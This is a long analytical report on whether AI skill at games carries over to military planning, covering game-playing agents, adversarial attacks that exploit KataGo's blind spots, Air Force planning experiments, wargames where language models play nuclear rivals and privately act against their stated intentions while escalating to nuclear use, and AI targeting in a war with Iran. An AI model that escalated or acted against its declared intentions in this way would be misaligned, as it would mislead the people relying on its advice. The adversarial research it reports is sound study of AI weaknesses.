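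Ataraxos adds a network that predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The network can learn to do this well because in self-play their true identities are always available afterwards. Before each move, Ataraxos fills in the board with likely arrangements, plays out its options up to 40 moves ahead and adjusts its choice, in a little over a second. It beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won more titles than any other Stratego player, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws.

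The latest result is about Generals.io, an online game in which two players expand across a map they mostly can't see and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in seven days on four graphics chips. It topped the public rankings in all ten weeks of a two-month trial. Once it had met the enemy's troops but before it had seen their base, one part of its network located the base to within one small block on 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for random guessing. The agent worked this out from indirect signs, as a good intelligence officer has to, but a public scoreboard also showed the exact size of the enemy's army.

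| System | Game | What players can't see | Players | Talk needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | Nothing | 2 | No | Beat a champion program at each game |
| Pluribus (2019) | Poker | Other players' cards | 6 | No | Beat leading professionals |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Enemy forces out of sight | 2 | No | Above 99.8 per cent of ranked players |
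| Cicero (2022) | Diplomacy | Others' private talks and next moves | 7 | Yes | Top 10 per cent of people who played more than one game |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | Which enemy piece is which | 2 | No | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against the most successful human player |
| Straka and colleagues' agent (2026) | Generals.io | Most of the map | 2 | No | Won 189 of 256 games against the player the community rates best ever |

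The Generals.io agent also weakens part of Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term goals. Its practice games lasted about 730 turns on average, and it was rewarded only for winning or losing at the end. By Barak and Edelman's reasoning, it should almost never have found anything to learn from. Straka and colleagues got round this by starting the two bases between two and six steps apart, so that even random play sometimes won. They moved the bases further apart once the agent could win 60 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. A long horizon is therefore no barrier when training can start with a shortened version of the problem and then lengthen it. For war, governments could do this only in simulation.

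The falling cost also matters for the argument about leads. Superhuman play at a new game used to require a large company, but university researchers can now achieve it. Once researchers publish a method, a rival can reach the same skill at that game within weeks.

### Superhuman players with blind spots

A program that beats every human champion may still lose badly to an opponent who studies it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their trial of AlphaStar didn't test for this, because its opponents didn't know whom they were playing and couldn't look for its weaknesses over many games.

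Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, but ordinary amateurs could beat it easily. Its most effective trick was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until too late.

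People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but this kind of position had rarely come up because no sensible player would create it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but every new attacker the researchers trained against a defended program found a way to win, usually with another version of the same ring trick.

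Go is a nearly ideal setting for defence, with fixed rules, no hidden information and unlimited practice. If developers can't remove one known type of blind spot there, a military planning system will probably have blind spots too. This supports Weisiger's expectation that a motivated enemy would look for them and find some. Such blind spots could also let the weaker side win, since the attacker in these experiments was far worse at Go than its victim.

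But the attackers had an advantage that an enemy may lack. They played enormous numbers of practice games against an exact, unchanging copy of KataGo. Niemeijer had far fewer attempts against Ataraxos, which may be why he won only one game in 20, even though he had three weeks, a cash bonus for every win, and the knowledge that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him. An army that keeps its planning system secret and changes it often would be closer to Ataraxos's position, while one that relies on an open-weight model would be closer to KataGo's, since an enemy could download the same model and attack it privately for months.

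### From simulated aircraft to real ones

Air combat has provided the clearest test of whether skill learned in simulation works in the physical world. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, also in a simulator. The fights allowed only guns, and the programs always knew exactly where the enemy aircraft was, which no real pilot does. Heron's program also often attacked head-on, which American pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision.

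Real flights began in December 2022 with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots sit on board. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during those dogfights. The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. DARPA didn't say which aircraft won.

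The tests show that programs trained largely in simulation can fly a real fighter safely in close combat, about three years and a great deal of rework after the 5–0 result. They don't show whether the programs still outperform human pilots outside simulation. Dogfighting is also an easy case for moving from simulation to reality, because engineers understand very well how an aircraft moves through air, they can correct the simulator after each flight, and a fight lasts minutes and usually has an obvious winner.

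Planning a whole mission is harder to simulate. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), a study from the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained AI agents on simplified attacks against air defences. The agents learned to coordinate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of jammers and decoys. But there have been very few real missions of this kind, and virtually all succeeded, so a program can't learn from their records what makes a mission fail.

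The researchers had to rely on simulation instead, and they describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A rough calculation suggests that accuracy is the bigger problem for a rich state, which could run many simulations at once. Ataraxos played 163 million games in training. If simulating one realistic air campaign took a minute, simulating that many would take about 310 years on one computer, but only 11 days on 10,000.

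More computers don't help if the simulator is wrong, and self-play can make the error worse. Suppose the simulator makes enemy radars a little too easy to jam. A program that plays millions of simulated campaigns will build its plans around jamming, because those plans win in the simulator. They would look superhuman there but fail in a real war. Straka and colleagues could rule out this problem by replaying 10,000 real games in their simulator and checking that every square matched on every turn, but nobody can check a war simulator that way.

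### From games to other kinds of reasoning

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can both play games and answer mathematics questions, so researchers have begun to test whether training on games improves its general reasoning.

SPIRAL, a 2025 method, trains language models by having them play simple text games against themselves, with a reward only for winning. Its developers reported improvements in reasoning outside the games. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that such training also rewards tricks that are useful only in one game, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. Their version adds marks for how the model thinks:

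A<sub>mod</sub> = A<sub>game</sub> × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A<sub>game</sub> is the credit for the game's result. The number φ, from 0 to 1, measures how general the reasoning was, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepened during the game. A win keeps its full credit if the model listed the cases and calculated the expected payoff, but it may keep none if the model used a rule of thumb about kings and queens. Another language model, GPT-4, does the marking.

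Feng and colleagues trained a small model on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, and then tested it on subjects it hadn't practised:

| Test | Before training | After SPIRAL | After Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 10% | – | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 3.3% | – | 13.3% |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 45% | 60% |

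The percentages make the gains look larger than they are. Each AIME set has 30 questions, so the model went from three right answers to six on one set and from one to four on the other. On the AMC's 40 questions, the model got two fewer right after training with SPIRAL than with no training. Stratagem also raised the model's score on a coding test by about 10 points, so the improvement probably isn't all luck.

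It is less clear that the games caused the improvement. GPT-4 rewarded the model for listing cases, applying general principles and building each step on the last, all of which help with competition mathematics. Training on another kind of problem with the same grading might have worked as well.

A similar doubt applies to *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests based on 12 popular video games such as StarCraft II and Pokémon Red. Park, Kim and colleagues also trained small models on records of stronger ones playing. On a web-shopping task, the game-trained models' scores rose from 0 per cent to 8.4 and 12.6 per cent. The task is unrelated to the games, so this is transfer, but the scores are still low. The small models were also copying a stronger model's way of planning, acting and reviewing its mistakes, so they may have learned how to work through a long task rather than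 skill at the games.

Skill at mathematics doesn't seem to bring skill at games either. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, at Connect Four. None of them won any of its ten games against a conventional search program, which judges a position by playing out random moves from it and sometimes makes mistakes. A good player going second can hold out for at least 20 moves, but the models lasted about 10 on average, so they were losing in the opening.

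Losing all thirty games is enough to show a real weakness. If the models had won one game in ten on average, they would have lost all thirty only about 4 per cent of the time. The models could play the game, since they won every time against an opponent that moved at random, and models of this class play the simpler game of Nim perfectly.

Rada and Lisý also checked whether weaker models were just recalling familiar positions. They recast noughts and crosses as an equivalent game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and win by holding three that add up to 15. Most models played it about as well as they had played the original. This is a modest kind of transfer, and it suggests that the models' mistakes come from how they reason about a position as well as from what they remember.

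The results in *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) are more worrying for anyone who wants a language model's advice in a crisis. Six mostly older or smaller models were given positions from the board game Ludo, and they chose the same move as a program that looks two moves ahead only 40 to 46 per cent of the time. This exaggerates their weakness a little, because the program beat a simple rule-following player in only 59 per cent of games, so some of the disagreements may not have been mistakes. But the models also changed their choices on an identical board when the researchers added a story about a grudge between the players. The story gave no reason to think that a different move would win, though a good strategist might respond to an opponent's history.

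The researchers wanted to know how well a model chooses moves itself, so they didn't ask it to write a Connect Four program, which would probably have won easily. A headquarters or a trading firm would let its model use any tool available. If somebody can write a problem down as a program, a model that can code may not need to be good at the game. That makes the missing simulator matter even more, because the model has to rely on its own judgment when nobody can write the problem down.

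### Chess players away from the board

People have believed for centuries that chess trains the mind, and psychologists have tested whether it produces "far transfer", meaning improvement at something very different from the skill practised. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016), in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?*, pooled 24 studies of schoolchildren and found a moderate benefit. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the benefit might have come from novelty or extra attention. A year later, the same researchers looked at better-controlled studies and found little of the effect. A large English trial gave chess lessons to classes of nine- and ten-year-olds in randomly chosen schools and found no improvement in their mathematics a year later.

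In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of a master's skill is familiarity with thousands of patterns that don't occur in algebra or on a battlefield.

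Economists have tested something closer to strategy with the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or passes, which makes the pot grow and gives the other player the same choice. The player with the last turn will take the money, so the other player should take it one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. By strict logic, the first player should end the game immediately, but hardly anybody does.

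*Field Centipedes* (Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, 2009) found that chess players played differently from other people. In its experiment, 69 per cent of the chess players who moved first, including every grandmaster, ended the game at once. Years of thinking backwards from the end of a chess game seemed to have carried over to a game played for money.

Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, ran the centipede game with top chess players again and got the opposite result: almost none of them stopped at once. They also tried a purer test, a counting game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and the first to reach 100 wins. A player who reaches 90 can always win, and so can one who reaches 80, 70 or any earlier multiple of ten. Many of the chess players worked this out, but a player's results in the counting game didn't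 predict what that player did in the centipede game.

Nobody has fully explained the conflict between the two centipede experiments, but the counting game suggests one reason to be cautious about both. Like a chess problem, the counting game has one right answer whatever the opponent thinks. In the centipede game, passing can be the better choice if the other player is likely to pass too, so the right move depends on a guess about another person. Chess players may be good at reasoning backwards but no better than anyone else at guessing what a stranger will do, and generals and diplomats have to do both.

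The human evidence is only a rough guide to AI, because a person has time to practise one or two things seriously, while a developer can train one model on thousands of tasks. Still, grandmasters have only a small or doubtful advantage outside their game, which is a reason to doubt that winning at a difficult game shows general strategic ability.

### What transfer has needed

Skill has carried over best where practice closely matched the real task. The Generals.io simulator reproduced the real game exactly, and engineers could correct the X-62A's software between flights. The Go attacks add the condition that opponents don't get unlimited chances to study the system.

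| Condition | War | Trading | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice matches the real task | Fairly well for aircraft and missiles, badly for morale and politics | Past prices are available, but not how others would have reacted to a new trader | Very well, if the attacker has a copy of the target's software |
| Rules stay the same | No | The exchange's rules do, but traders' behaviour changes | Until somebody repairs or replaces the software |
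| Clear score | For single engagements | Profit, with a lot of luck mixed in | Yes, the break-in works or it doesn't |
| Millions of attempts | Only in simulation | For very short-term trades | Yes, on a private copy |
| Opponents can't study the system for long | Unlikely in a long war | Rivals see only its trades | Often, since one success may be enough |

Hacking meets nearly all of the conditions, so superhuman performance on practice targets should carry over to real ones better than it would in war or trading. The main difficulty is that an attacker can copy a single program to practise on, but has to discover the layout and defenders of a large organisation's network during the attack.

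A trading program can replay twenty years of prices any number of times, but the replay won't show how other people would have reacted to its buying and selling. This hardly matters for small, quick trades, because one more buyer barely moves the price. It matters more for a fund that trades on a large scale, because its trades change the market the program learned from.

Military tasks divide in a similar way. Intercepting a missile, flying a dogfight or routing supply trucks has a measurable result and obeys physical laws that engineers can simulate. Commanding a campaign depends on how long soldiers will keep fighting and what an enemy government will accept, and nobody has a simulator for either. Sokota and colleagues likewise recommend their method for problems where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. A country could therefore have superhuman pilots and missile defences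 while its grand strategy remained about as good as its leaders'. General-purpose language models might eventually overcome this limit by learning about people from books, history and conversation. Crisis wargames test that more directly than Connect Four does.

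## Military planning: how AI compares with human planners

A military planning staff turns a commander's aim into orders. Its officers work out what the mission needs and what the enemy will probably do, then draft several courses of action, each with its own forces, routes, timing and risks. They look for weak points in each draft by testing it in a wargame, in which the two sides take turns to act and react. The commander chooses a course of action, and the staff writes the detailed orders. During a battle, small teams called battle managers do a shorter version of this work in minutes. For example, they decide which aircraft should attack a newly found missile launcher.

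Armed forces and researchers have mostly tested AI on the quick decisions of battle managers, on running wargames, and on the choices national leaders would face in a crisis.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published the most direct comparisons between AI tools and human planners. It divides the work of command into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to the defence technology news site DefenseScoop. In 2025 it tried AI on three of the 13 in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Company and Air Force programmers wrote new tools during each experiment, and the Air Force compared the results with those of crews working without AI.

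Edwards (2025), in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*, describes DASH-1, which tested how people decide whether something in a battle calls for action. American and Canadian personnel ran through one combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, they decided seven times faster with AI, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. The tools made about as many errors as people did. But the crew had already practised once by the time it got the AI, which may explain some of the gain. Deciding seven times faster also let the crew handle only twice as many problems, which is what would happen if those decisions had taken a little under 60 per cent of its time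 without AI.

DASH-2 was about choosing the best weapon for a target that the crew had already identified. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an account by the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with similar accuracy. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as not considering which sensor suits the weather.

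Subtle mistakes matter more when there are many plans to check. Two companies' tools each offered more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Even at 90 per cent, 30 of 300 options would be invalid, and an officer checking one option a minute would need five hours to find them all. The extra options therefore help only if the software can rank them well.

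DASH-3, held in September, tested the planning of whole courses of action, including the refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming that support a strike. Six company teams and one Air Force team built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI systems could produce a course of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

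### Why the best tool did so well

Several features of DASH-3 favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that he deliberately took the crews outside their normal training. Besides air strikes, they had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally use real performance data on classified networks, but the Air Force gave them unclassified approximations so that companies could take part.

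The people and the tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which covered the commander's aims and the performance of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools didn't. But the company with the winning tool had first reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent score therefore reflects the programmers' preparation as well as the software, and in a war somebody would have to redo that preparation whenever the data changed.

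The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with the crews as a whole. Its account gives no scores for the best crew or the other tools, so part of the gap may come from comparing a top performer with an average.

Some of these limits make the test more realistic, because officers in real wars are also tired, face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. DASH-3 is fairly good evidence that AI can help a crew struggling with unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work, and in the narrower task of DASH-2 the two sides were about equally accurate.

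Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step had the winning tool's 97 per cent success rate, errors were independent and nobody corrected them, all 13 steps would be right only about 67 per cent of the time.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three DASH decisions in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and could do five or six with the tool. The article gives no accuracy figures. The crews both used and judged the software, while its programmers sat behind them and changed it to suit them, which is a good way to develop a tool but a poor way to measure its performance. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making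 Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports that Ohlund said in July that analysis was still under way and that early trends matched the previous results.

Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that teams of people and machines would outperform either alone. This seems reasonable for tools that still make subtle mistakes, but it may stop being true as they improve, as happened in chess.

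### AI as referee and adviser

Staff colleges have tried AI on slower work. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College wargamed a campaign to reopen sea routes in the Indo-Pacific against a powerful enemy, with an AI system as referee. The officers entered each unit's task and position in a standard table, and the system estimated losses, fuel stocks and what each side had discovered, using tables of missile hit rates. The officers spent about a minute checking its ruling before the next turn.

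*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students at the college, reports that two groups of 16 using an AI system finished a total of nine wargame turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two. The article describes this as a fivefold gain, but the gain for each group may have been smaller because the nine turns were a combined total. On the sixth turn, the system flagged a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had missed. The article also argues that the system's hundreds of random trials within each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. Those trials show how much luck matters to one plan, but they don't test any more plans.

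The officers had to correct the referee repeatedly. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, so they made the enemy deadlier. They also had to stop it from moving supply units without orders. Earlier systems that lacked its safeguards had favoured the American side. This kind of error is dangerous in a wargame because it makes the favoured side's weak plans look strong.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran its first wargame experiment with AI on 28 November. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI produced a coherent story when it played a whole game by itself but made "critical procedural failures". When it assisted people, it was good at teaching them the rules but worse at applying them. It did much better after the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format. As with the winning tool in DASH-3, its performance depended a lot on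 how well people had prepared the material.

Planners can lose time by trusting a bad suggestion from an AI, as happened in an exercise at the US Army War College that July. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that asked Donovan, a Scale AI planning assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan early in a wargame. The plan looked sound but needed resources the team didn't have. The players took half an hour to notice, and even then one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

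Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. Their anecdotes about a 2024 model are thin evidence for such a broad claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that language models have solved since. Their worry about misplaced trust applies to more capable models too. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time, officers have less reason to check it and will probably be worse at spotting its mistakes.

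### AI in simulated crises

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of people and AI in a crisis. In it, 214 people with national security backgrounds worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and a swarm of Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they chose a response. Lamparth and colleagues then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same scenario, 80 times for each set-up.

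The models' choices were similar to people's overall but differed on individual actions. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as people did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets automatically. After a restrained first choice, people went on to make an aggressive one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o.

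The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. These models would have been of little use to a commander who wants a staff to argue over a plan. But the study can't show whether the experts or the models decided better, because the researchers designed the crisis to have no best answer. The models are also several generations old.

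In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one.

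Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. At least one side used them in 95 per cent of games, according to *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

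The results also depended heavily on the scenario:

| Model | Games with no deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

In one game with a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory a turn before the end and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland, and won. Claude Sonnet 4 lost all three of their games under a deadline, but a headquarters that had tested both models only in open-ended games would have picked it. The sample is small, and Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have affected the results.

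Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, think people have drawn the wrong lessons from such games. They argue that wargames are for studying human judgment under pressure, so treating them as a search for the best strategy is a "category error". Researchers can learn about language models from games between them, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

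Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible reason why the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, so those doubts never enter the training data.

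Their objection is convincing against using these games to predict how human leaders would behave. It is weaker against using them to learn what a model would recommend to a government that asked for its advice, because that government needs information about the model. But Payne's models played the leader, with no advisers to overrule them and no real population at risk, and a model might behave differently as one adviser among several.

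### A viable plan and a winning plan

None of these tests set an AI-planned force against a human-planned one:

| Test | What the AI did | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-3 | Drafted courses of action | Evaluators ruled on whether each plan was viable |
| Army staff college | Refereed a wargame | Number of turns, and the opinion of senior observers |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Played a team of advisers | How closely its choices matched those of experts |
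| Payne | Played both leaders | The rules of the game, against another AI |

In DASH-3, a plan counts as "viable" if evaluators accepted it. They can check whether the aircraft have enough fuel, the missiles have enough range and the timings fit together, but not how an enemy would react. Suppose an AI drafts 100 plans for attacking a port and 97 pass. If all 97 approach from the south because that route is shortest, an enemy that guesses this can move its air defences there and defeat them all.

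Judges can also reject a plan that would have won. The German army's high command repeatedly turned down Erich von Manstein's proposal for the attack on France before Hitler adopted a version of it in 1940. A tool tuned to please evaluators might learn to avoid such plans.

Viability still matters, because a force that runs out of fuel will probably lose. Suppose that a viable plan from either source wins 60 per cent of the time and that other plans always fail. Using the DASH-3 figures, a randomly chosen crew plan would win about 29 per cent of the time and one from the best tool about 58 per cent. But if the tool's plans were more predictable and won only 30 per cent of the time when viable, its overall figure would fall to 29 per cent and the advantage would disappear. DASH-3 didn't measure how often viable plans from either source would win.

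### The missing trial

Scale AI, which sells planning software and would benefit from wider testing, acknowledges in *Agentic Warfare* that AI wargaming has produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide what the military buys. It wants every major American wargame that uses AI to compare staffs that have AI tools with staffs that don't. That would be an improvement, but if both staffs face the same scripted enemy, the comparison would measure only how much AI improves a staff's absolute performance, not how much advantage it gives over an opponent.

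A better trial would have two headquarters with equal forces and equal intelligence fight each other, one planning with AI and one without. They would swap sides and scenarios between games. The referees wouldn't know which side had the AI, and they wouldn't rely on the same model themselves. Some games would give AI to both sides, to find out whether that removes the advantage. Others would let the human side study the AI's earlier plans first, since the attacks on Go programs suggest that a strong system might fail against an opponent who has studied it.

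The trial would usually need about 30 games to show that the result wasn't luck if the side with AI had a true win rate of 75 per cent, and about 200 if the rate were 60 per cent. One of the Air Force's large wargames in March 2026 took two weeks and more than 150 people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, so the trial would have to use much smaller games, such as a single air raid played in an afternoon. The AlphaDogfight Trials set a program against a pilot, but they tested flying, not planning. Combat use of AI, such as the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, involves a real enemy but has no comparison group.

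No armed force appears to have published a trial like this by the start of December 2026. The US Air Force seems closest to being able to run one. In late 2025 it asked companies for AI agents that could represent every participant in a wargame and play against each other, or with or against people. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that it planned to use AI for both the American and the enemy side. Niewood also suggested building AI versions of individual commanders, to capture some of the confusion of war.

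Those artificial commanders would have to behave differently from one another. The models that Lamparth and colleagues tested could not do this, even when one team consisted of pacifists and another of sociopaths. Newer models may be better at it. If they aren't, planners who practise against an artificial Chinese general may only be learning to beat the model.

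## War: whether faster and better planning decides outcomes

The United States has fought a war in which AI did much of the targeting work. Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign in the Iran war that Scharre discusses, lasted 38 days and ran alongside Israeli strikes. American forces chose targets much faster than in earlier wars and hit more than 13,000 of them. Nine months after the war began, Iran's government was still in power and still fighting the United States over the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

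Nobody can say exactly what the same forces would have done without AI, but the war shows how much resulted from choosing targets quickly.

### How Maven works

The Maven Smart System grew out of a project that the Pentagon started in 2017 to spot objects in drone video. The software company Palantir now builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe the steps from collecting information to hitting a target:

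1. Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts confirm or reject the label.
3. Officers ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations, and the software ranks the list by importance.
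4. For each target, the software compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and suggests a match.
5. An officer picks an option and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. When damage reports come in, the software draws up a new list.

In late 2024 Palantir added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, so officers could ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude, because Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

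Much of the time Maven saves is time analysts used to spend collecting data. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same people could do about 33 times as much analysis. CSIS also cites army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises are easier than wars, but even if the reduction in staff were much less than a hundredfold in combat, it would still be large.

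Officials made similar claims during the war. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that coordinating targets across the region now took hours instead of weeks. He was asking for money to expand the system.

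The most concrete claim is about defence. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI cut the time for a threat warning to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers 170 to 250 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, so many of the old warnings would have come too late. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes the commander's conclusion in its title.

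Outsiders can check very little of this. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the software had produced in the war (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026), and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on the software's performance.

### The pace of the strikes

The number of targets hit each day fell as the war went on. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 after 13 days, and a later edition gives more than 11,000 after 29. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to Klare.

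| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | About 2,000 | About 220 |

If slow target selection had been holding the campaign back, a faster system should have kept the pace up. The decline suggests something else ran short, such as aircraft, missiles or targets worth hitting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Cooper was telling the White House that CENTCOM had mostly exhausted its target list. American commanders had complained of the same problem in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven.

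According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, noted that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria, while American forces hit that many targets in Iran in four days. Software can't explain the whole difference, because Iran had a navy, air defences and arms factories to bomb, while Islamic State was mostly a militia.

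### What the campaign achieved

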